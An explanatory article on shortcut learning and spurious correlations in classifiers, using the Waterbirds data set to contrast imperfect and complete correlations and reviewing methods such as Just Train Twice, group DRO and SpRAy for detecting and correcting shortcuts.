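# Imperfect and complete spurious correlation: when a shortcut can be detected from training data

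## Shortcuts, groups and counterexamples

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for example a diagnosis to an X-ray image. Developers usually build one by collecting labelled examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. Any way of matching the labels counts, so the classifier can learn to rely on any property that correlates with them in the training examples. When that property is not the one the developers had in mind, the classifier scores well on data like its training data and fails where the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They also write about spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but took its cues from the faces of the people asking.

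In a well-known case, Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, explain that technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position partly indicated how common the disease was.

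Some training sets contain a few examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, and a method can detect the shortcut by looking for them. Other training sets contain no such examples, so the shortcut can't be found by looking at the training data.

### The Waterbirds data set

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a data set and called it Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each the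 other background. This produced 4,795 training images in four cells.

| Label | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Other papers do not always assign these counts to the correct groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists the same four numbers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) also lists them but assigns them to the wrong groups, making waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. That order can't be right, because Sagawa and colleagues name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of waterbirds in the training set at 23%, which fits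 1,113 out of 4,795. The error is in a description of the data and probably did not affect the experiments.

The *intended feature* is the kind of bird, which the label is meant to track. The background is the *shortcut* because it predicts the label in training but won't in settings where ducks appear in woodland. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups, one per cell of the table. In two of them, the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, the bird and the background indicate different labels. Those 240 images are *conflicting examples*. Because their labels follow the bird, they are also *counterexamples*, and their two groups are the *minority groups*. The *counterexample rate*, the share of training examples that are counterexamples, is 240 out of 4,795, or 5.0%.

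A conflicting example is not always a counterexample. If a hurried labeller marked a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird because of the forest, the bird and background would conflict, but the label would follow the background. Such an image is a *shortcut-labelled example*. Waterbirds has none, because Sagawa and colleagues derived each label from the bird's species, regardless of the background.

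### How 97.3% on average goes with 72.6% on the worst group

*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here the loss ℓ grows as the model's output for input x moves away from the label y. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the total weight.

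*Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on Waterbirds in the standard way and reported 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% worst-group accuracy. Comparing the accuracy they reported for each group with its number of training examples shows how the average can be so much higher than the worst-group accuracy.

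| Group | Share of training set | Test accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.3% | 72.44 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 2.81 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 96.3% | 21.23 |
| All | 100% | | 97.33 |

The model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, but this barely lowers its average accuracy. If it misclassified all of them, the average would fall only to 96.5%. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

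Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their test set, because a 5% share would have left too few images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. In this calculation, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so the 97.3% average describes performance on data like the training data, where 95% of waterbirds appear on water. If they had weighted the two backgrounds evenly and kept the proportion of landbirds to waterbirds, the same model would have scored about 86%.

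Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training settings that barely change the average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with ordinary settings, they got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%, and after a single pass over the data they were 93.8% and 6.7%. Liu and colleagues' 72.6% is relatively high because they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of images whose backgrounds they knew. More recent baselines are similar. For example, *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 73.2% on the worst group for standard training, plus or minus 4.2 points over three runs.

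Training accuracy does not reveal the problem either. The model that scored 60.0% on its worst group in testing had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but had not learned a rule that worked on new waterbirds on land. Training accuracy was more informative for the model that saw the data only once, which got just 7.1% of its worst group right even in training, as one would expect if the background is easier to learn than the bird. Just Train Twice, the method Liu and colleagues named their paper after, builds on this by looking for counterexamples among a first model's mistakes.

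### Emptying the two minority cells

If we remove the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, bird and background agree on all 4,555 remaining images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a paper about learning in this situation, calls this a *complete correlation*, meaning that the shortcut predicts the training labels with perfect accuracy. A training set with any counterexamples has an *imperfect correlation*.

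A classifier might follow either of two rules. The bird rule predicts "waterbird" when the bird is a waterbird, and the background rule predicts "waterbird" when there is water behind the bird. On the full training set, the bird rule gets all 4,795 labels right and the background rule gets 4,555. The 240 counterexamples show that the labels follow the bird rule, even if standard training makes poor use of them. On the reduced set, both rules get all 4,555 labels right, so no method that uses only those labelled images can tell which rule the labels follow. For that reason, *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which reports tests on versions of Waterbirds and two other benchmarks with the correlation made complete, predicts that existing methods such as Just Train Twice would fail there.

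Kirichenko and colleagues ran the experiment with standard training. They generated versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% and 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. Going from 5% counterexamples to none lowered it more than going from an even split to 5%.

They also tested the same models on birds against plain grey. The model from the 100% version reached 94% on its worst group, close to the 94.7% of the model from the balanced version. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but on ordinary test images the background overrode this. Its starting weights came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which helped it recognise the birds. In a second set of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network on images with a handwritten digit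 in the top half and a picture that was harder to classify, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

The labels fit both rules in each case, so they don't determine the 38.4% or the 0%. When two rules fit equally well, the result depends on the network, what it learned beforehand and how easy each feature is to learn.

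### What makes a correlation spurious

The literature usually calls the link between background and label in Waterbirds a spurious correlation. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, which arises by coincidence or through a third variable. That definition does not separate harmful correlations from harmless ones. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

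Bell and Wang closely read 65 machine-learning papers in the first stage of their survey and found very few that used a causal definition. In practice, the researchers judged correlations on other grounds, which Bell and Wang sort into four kinds: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether the correlation holds on new data, whether a human would use the feature, and whether using it does social or ethical harm. The metal token in the X-rays could be spurious in any of these four senses. The definitions of intended feature and shortcut given above depend on relevance and on whether the correlation holds where the model will be used, but not on whether a human would use the feature or whether using it does harm.

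Which features are relevant depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the same birds in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. If the task were to classify habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, as waterbirds really are more often on water, from those introduced by sampling, as when only the photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Both kinds can produce the same table of counts, so one cannot tell them apart from the counts.

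*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation spurious only if the attribute occurs with more than one label, which excludes complete correlations. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, and that its strength should not decide whether it is. They seem to be right, because under the narrower definition, deleting the 240 counterexamples would rid Waterbirds of its spurious correlation, even though worst-group accuracy then drops to 38.4%.

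Whether an example counts as a counterexample also depends on the model's purpose. If an ecologist uses the original training set, with its labels unchanged, to train a model of habitat, the kind of bird becomes the shortcut. The same 240 images still conflict, but their labels follow the bird, so for the ecologist they are shortcut-labelled examples. The labels on conflicting examples can show which feature the labelling followed, but someone who knows the purpose has to judge whether that feature is the intended one.

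### Three cases to tell apart

A training set with a shortcut can therefore be in one of three situations, shown below for Waterbirds, where the intended feature is the kind of bird.

| Case | Conflicting images | What their labels follow | Fit of bird rule | Fit of background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples present | 240 | The bird | 100% | 95.0% |
| No conflicting examples | 0 | (none to label) | 100% | 100% |
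| Conflicting examples labelled by the shortcut | 240 | The background | 95.0% | 100% |

When the training data contains counterexamples, the intended rule fits the labels better than the shortcut does, and the practical problem is finding the counterexamples and giving them enough weight. With no conflicting examples, the two rules fit equally well, and something other than the labelled training set has to decide between them. When the shortcut has determined the labels on the conflicting examples, the shortcut fits better than the intended rule. Giving more weight to images that the background rule fits poorly then doesn't help, because there are none, and fitting the labels more accurately takes the model further from what its developers wanted. People produce labels of this kind when they approve a chatbot's wrong answer because it sounds right.

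Real data can mix the first and last of these. Suppose k of the 240 conflicting images have labels that match the background and the rest have labels that match the bird. The bird rule then misclassifies k images and the background rule misclassifies 240 − k, so the intended bird rule fits better only when k is below 120.

Counting labels against backgrounds cannot distinguish the second case from the last. A waterbird on land that is labelled "landbird" is counted as a landbird on land, in the largest cell. If the background had determined all 240 of those labels, the table would show 3,554 landbirds on land, 1,241 waterbirds on water and two empty cells, as in a complete correlation. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the labels against the birds in the images.

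## Checking whether a training set contains counterexamples

If someone already suspects a particular shortcut, people can count its counterexamples directly. Otherwise, the developer needs software to pick out unusual examples, and then someone has to look at them and work out what the shortcut might be.

### Counting with a suspected shortcut

Suppose a developer suspects that the background is a shortcut in a collection of bird photographs. She draws images at random from each class, and an annotator records the background of each one. A second annotator, who does not see the labels, records the kind of bird. Without the second record, the developer would miss any labels that were based on the background instead of the bird.

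She then sorts the conflicting images into counterexamples and shortcut-labelled examples. She enters the counterexamples in the two minority cells of a group table like the one for Waterbirds and tallies the shortcut-labelled examples separately.

The two minority cells also need to be checked separately. Suppose Waterbirds had its 56 waterbirds on land but no landbirds on water. The training set would contain 56 counterexamples to the background rule. But a model could still fit every label with the rule "waterbird if the picture contains a waterbird or water", and that rule gets every landbird on water wrong.

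For text, a program can often count the counterexamples. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, represents suspected features as true-or-false expressions and uses them to sort texts into balanced groups without human annotators. Evaluating such an expression on the whole training set removes the sampling error, but the program will still miss wordings that the expression does not cover.

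### What a count of zero rules out

If a share p of the training examples are counterexamples, a random sample of n examples contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none can ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of that result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial had a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

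If an auditor checks 1,000 examples and finds no counterexample, the counterexample rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A training set of 100,000 examples could still contain up to about 300 counterexamples. Waterbirds has only 240, although they make up a much larger share of its data.

The rule also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and gender groups in drug trials. This matters when one class is small. If 23% of the images are waterbirds, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 230 waterbirds, and finding none on land shows only that fewer than 1.3% of waterbirds are on land. With 500 images from each class and no counterexamples, the limit would be 0.6% for both classes.

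A developer can use the same formula to decide how many examples to audit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one counterexample, she needs 59 examples if the counterexample rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

These figures assume that the annotators make no mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the counterexamples, the limit from 1,000 examples rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%. False positives are more misleading, because an annotator who misreads 1% of the backgrounds will report about ten counterexamples in 1,000 even if there are none. Someone should therefore recheck every flagged image.

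### Cells that are empty by chance and cells that are empty by design

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of empty cell. A *sampling zero* is a cell that the collection procedure could have filled but by chance did not, so collecting more data in the same way will eventually produce counterexamples. A *structural zero* is a cell that the procedure could not have filled, so the developer has to change how she collects data or find another source of information.

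The counts look the same in both cases. *Missing data as data* argues that, in official records, an observed zero is not evidence that something does not exist, though a zero from nearly the whole population is stronger evidence than a zero from a small part of it. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to find out how each class was gathered, which means finding out where the examples came from, what equipment recorded them, and what the inclusion rules were. Then she can ask whether that procedure could have produced a counterexample.

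Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a plausible case in which one hospital mostly does preventive examinations and sends images of healthy tissue, while another specialises in breast cancer and sends mostly tumours. Their laboratories produce images with different colour casts. If the cancer hospital sometimes sends healthy tissue but the training set has no such images, the empty cell is a sampling zero. If the collectors accepted only confirmed tumours from that hospital, it is a structural zero.

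Their experiments also produced a sampling zero by accident. In one data set, a hospital had supplied 490 images of healthy tissue and 10 of tumours. A few of its images had a black bar on them, and all of those showed healthy tissue. The bar could have appeared on a tumour image, but there were only ten tumour images. If each of the hospital's images has a 5% chance of having the bar, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten has it.

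This calculation is useful when someone knows roughly how common the missing combination is. If 5% of waterbird sightings in field records are on land, a random set of 20 waterbird photographs has about a 36% chance of containing none on land. A random set of 1,113 would almost certainly contain some, so their absence suggests an undocumented selection rule.

### Searching without a suspect

Several methods look for counterexamples even when the shortcut is unknown. Some, such as Just Train Twice, use the mistakes of a first, deliberately limited model. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the positions of examples in a trained model's feature space.

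They start with a network that they trained in the standard way. Before it assigns a label, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. For each class they compute the centroid, which is the average of the features of all examples in the class. Then they compare each example's distance from its own centroid with its distance from the nearest centroid of another class:

$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_{\text{own}}\rVert^2 - \lVert x - C_{\text{other}}\rVert^2$$

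If d is negative, the example lies closer to its own class. If the background dominates the features, a waterbird on land will lie closer to the landbirds, so its d will be positive.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about this in a simplified setting with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. An example has the features x = (Ba, y, δ), where a is the shortcut (1 or −1), B is its strength and δ is random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability ρ, which lies strictly between 0.5 and 1. On average the noise cancels out, so the centroid of class y is ((2ρ − 1)By, y, 0). The other centroid is its mirror image, and the formula for d simplifies to

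$$d = -4\left[1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\,a\,y\right]$$

When the shortcut agrees with the label, ay is 1 and d is negative. For a counterexample, ay is −1, and d is positive as long as (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1, which is a simpler form of the theorem's condition. When this condition holds, two examples of the same class have d values with opposite signs exactly when they differ in the shortcut.

For instance, with B = 2 and ρ = 0.95, d is −18.4 for a waterbird on water and 10.4 for a waterbird on land, so the test separates them. With ρ = 0.6, the two values are −7.2 and −0.8, and the test finds no counterexamples.

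The method also finds no deviating examples if the correlation is complete (ρ = 1), because every example agrees with the shortcut and every d is negative. It finds none if the shortcut and the label are uncorrelated (ρ = 0.5) either. A developer who finds no deviating examples therefore can't tell whether the training set has no shortcut, a weak one or a complete correlation. The method leaves out any class in which it finds no deviating examples.

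When counterexamples exist, the test can be very useful. On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues used the groups it found to raise worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1%, compared with 74.0% using randomly chosen groups. But a person still needs to check the deviating examples, because a waterbird on water mislabelled "landbird" would also lie near the wrong centroid.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed disturbance to each training input once a model has finished training and checks whether the model's prediction changes. It changes far more often for counterexamples. Kumar attributes this to the model fitting counterexamples one by one while classifying the other examples by a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true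 groups. With a complete correlation, predictions would presumably still change more easily for some images than for others, but none of those images would be counterexamples.

### How detection and correction did with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested detection and correction under harder conditions than most papers. They used four data sets of 1,000 images each: Squares (synthetic images of a square whose brightness determines the label), two sets of celebrity faces from the CelebA collection, one labelled by smile and the other by blond hair, and tissue images from Camelyon17. In the symmetric versions, 2% of the images in each class were counterexamples, so each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. The asymmetric versions had only one minority group. A fifth data set, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles in which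 maturity and size are naturally correlated.

To detect shortcuts, they used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which maps what contributed to the model's decision on each image and groups images with similar maps. A person then judges which groups reflect a shortcut. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and accuracies they report for the symmetric versions.

| Data set | Shortcut | Counterexamples present | Images SpRAy placed in the minority groups | Of these, true counterexamples |
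|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| CelebA Smiling | Watermark opacity | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Camelyon17, tumour class only | Colour cast | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| CelebA Blond | Gender | 20 | No usable groups | |

The labels for the smiling faces were poor, since more than two thirds of the images assigned to minority groups did not belong there. But they were still useful for checking whether counterexamples exist, because 13 of the 42 images were counterexamples, and a random sample of 42 would contain about one.

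Delzer and Bender knew what the shortcuts were and tried many settings until the groups looked right. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone without their prior knowledge could reproduce the results. SpRAy also grouped images by features they had not planned, such as the black bar in Camelyon17. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

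They then compared five ways of correcting a model that had learned the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers from each group. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, and RR-ClArC penalises the model's sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the model's decision and asks a teacher whether the class really changed. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The table gives the mean of the four group accuracies, in per cent, for the symmetric versions and Follicles.

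| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| CelebA Blond | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions Delzer and Bender tested, but it did not improve the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Its lead was also partly due to its teacher, a model they had trained on a balanced version of the data. In practice, a human expert would have to be the teacher. DFR did badly partly because it had only eight images per group to retrain on, and in most cases the model already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing to learn from them.

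When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with SpRAy's, the results usually got worse. RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on CelebA Smiling. On Squares, however, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation set, which has only two images per minority group. A model's accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models.

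### The wrong shortcut, or more than one

A group table covers only the shortcut that the auditor chose to check. If she checks for a photographer's signature and finds it equally often in both classes, the background could still match the label in every image.

Even if she names a real shortcut, there may be another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars data set to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has an urban or country background and, next to the car, an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

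An auditor who checked either shortcut alone would find counterexamples in 5% of the images, which might reassure her. But the images in which both shortcuts are wrong are the hardest for the model, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three of them on average. About 8% of such samples would contain none. Separate tables for the two shortcuts don't show how often both are wrong, which could be anywhere from 0% to 5% of the images. To find out, she has to label both shortcuts on the same images and count the combinations.

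Li, Evtimov and colleagues also tested methods that were given information about only one of the two shortcuts. The table shows the drop in a model's accuracy, in percentage points, from data like the training data to data where one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer.

| Training method | Shortcut labels used | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
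| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When only the background was labelled, Group DRO made the model rely less on the background and more on the object, and the reverse happened when only the object was labelled. This is probably because the unlabelled shortcut still predicts the training labels 95% of the time, so the model can use it instead. An auditor who fixes one shortcut should therefore repeat the check on the corrected model.

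### Validation data from the same source

Developers normally test a model on data held out from the same collection, which has the same correlation as the training data. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected model for Camelyon17 scored 99.0% on validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from each group. On Squares, the figures were 97.5% and 51.1%. A high score on such validation data is therefore not evidence against a shortcut, and a group table of that data will usually have the same empty cells as one of the training set.

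ImageNet's training and validation sets happened to differ. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the validation images of cartons do. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76.1% of validation images overall. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the model's overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

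Published results can also depend on a better validation set than most developers have. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as needing no group labels for training or validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it as using group labels in validation, which matches how Liu and colleagues chose their settings. Someone who can't label a validation set for the shortcut should not expect the accuracy Liu and colleagues reported.

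Data from a different source is a better test, but average accuracy on it can still hide a shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks on which models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on data from elsewhere. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Within these benchmarks they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the outside data, on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. A developer who obtains data from a second hospital or website should therefore also label it for the suspected shortcut and compare the model's accuracy across the resulting groups.

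## Finding counterexamples through a first model's mistakes

A developer who labels backgrounds by hand can usually check only a sample of the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) searches the whole set without background labels by training a deliberately limited first model and collecting the examples it misclassifies. If that model has learned mainly the shortcut, those examples should include many of the counterexamples.

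### Training twice

Liu and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train an identification model in the standard way, but stop after T epochs. An epoch is one pass over the training set.
2. Collect the *error set* E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in E appears λ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a final model on the new set in the standard way.

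In symbols, with f_id for the identification model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i,y_i) : f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

and the final model minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

Setting λ to 1 gives standard training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used T = 60 and λ = 100. They also used CelebA face images, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With so many images, one epoch was enough for the identification model, and they set λ to 50.

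They compared JTT with group DRO, which trains the model to lower the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so its accuracy is roughly an upper limit for methods that don't use group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is words such as "never", which contradictions often contain. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

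| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. It also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

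Group DRO works well only if something stops the model from fitting the training set perfectly. A model that fits every example has almost no loss on any group, so there is no group left to improve. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 41.1% in CelebA, the latter no better than standard training. A strong penalty on large parameter values raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. A correction that treats the loss of small groups as higher than measured, together with a wider search over settings, raised them further to 91.4% and 88.9%.

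### Why a limited model learns the shortcut first

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used coloured handwritten digits to show that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. In 99% of the training images, each digit had its own colour. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour instead, so that the digit was the possible shortcut, the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

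They also recorded the loss during training. When the shortcut was the easier feature to learn, the loss on images that matched it fell quickly to nearly zero. The loss on the conflicting images rose at first and fell only after the model had learned the matching images. When the shortcut was the harder feature to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of a very wide network. Let β_s be the strength of the shortcut, β_c the strength of the intended feature and α the share of training examples on which the shortcut matches the label. If

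$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

there is a period at the start of training in which the expected loss is below log 2 for the matching examples and above log 2 for the counterexamples. A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of exactly log 2, so during this period the model leans towards the wrong label on the counterexamples.

The factor 2α − 1 appears because the counterexamples pull the model away from the shortcut while the other examples pull it towards the shortcut. On Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is more than about 11% stronger than the bird. With α at 0.75, the background must be more than twice as strong.

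The period ends because a large network can memorise individual images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) argues that, among models that fit every training example, training favours those that have to memorise fewer of them. If the shortcut is less noisy than the intended feature, a model that relies on the shortcut has less to memorise, even counting the counterexamples. In a small artificial example, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares data with and without random details that are unique to each example. Without these details, a model trained in the standard way first learns the shortcut but later switches to the intended feature, because only that feature can fit the counterexamples. When the details are present, the model memorises the counterexamples and keeps relying on the shortcut.

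JTT is sensitive to T, the number of epochs for which the identification model trains. If the model trains for too long, it memorizes the counterexamples and the error set empties. If it trains too briefly, it also makes many mistakes unrelated to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped outside that range.

### What the error set contains

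Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to examine the error set afterwards. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it had about 257 images.

They also report each group's *enrichment*, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. The enrichment was 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. For example, waterbirds on water are 22.0% of the training set, so they made up about 2.40 × 22.0% = 53% of the error set, or 136 images. The last two columns below, calculated from these counts, show the share each group would have of the final model's training data with λ = 100.

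| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training set | Share after repetition | Share after repetition without waterbirds on water in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% | 23.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% | 41.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% | 29.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% | 6.3% |
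| Background matches label | 4,555 | 140 | 95.0% | 60.9% | 29.5% |

The error set contained about 117 of the 240 counterexamples, but more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which are not counterexamples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the identification model misclassified these images because waterbirds are the rarer class.

When Liu and colleagues removed these extra images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The last column suggests that this happened because the background became a shortcut in the opposite direction. Without the extra images, most of the waterbirds the final model trains on are on land and most of the landbirds are on water. With them, about 68% of the images with water and 56% of those with land show waterbirds, so the background is a weak predictor of the label. Part of the drop may also be due to the settings, which Liu and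 colleagues had chosen for the full error set.

Knowing which images are counterexamples is not enough. When Liu and colleagues used group labels to identify the true counterexamples and repeated them in training, worst-group accuracy reached only 75.9%. How many images in the error set came from each group mattered much more than which particular images it contained. Swapping each image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

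The error set is a good place to check whether a training set contains counterexamples. In Waterbirds, about 46% of the 257 images in the error set were counterexamples, compared with about 5% expected in a random sample of the same size. But the error set left out 116 of the 184 landbirds on water, so it is a poor basis for estimating the counterexample rate.

On the other data sets, the error set was less concentrated on counterexamples to the shortcut. On CelebA, it had about 14,000 images, and roughly three quarters of them showed blond women, whose hair colour matches the shortcut. On MultiNLI, it contained about 30% of the training set, but only 2.2% of those examples came from the worst group.

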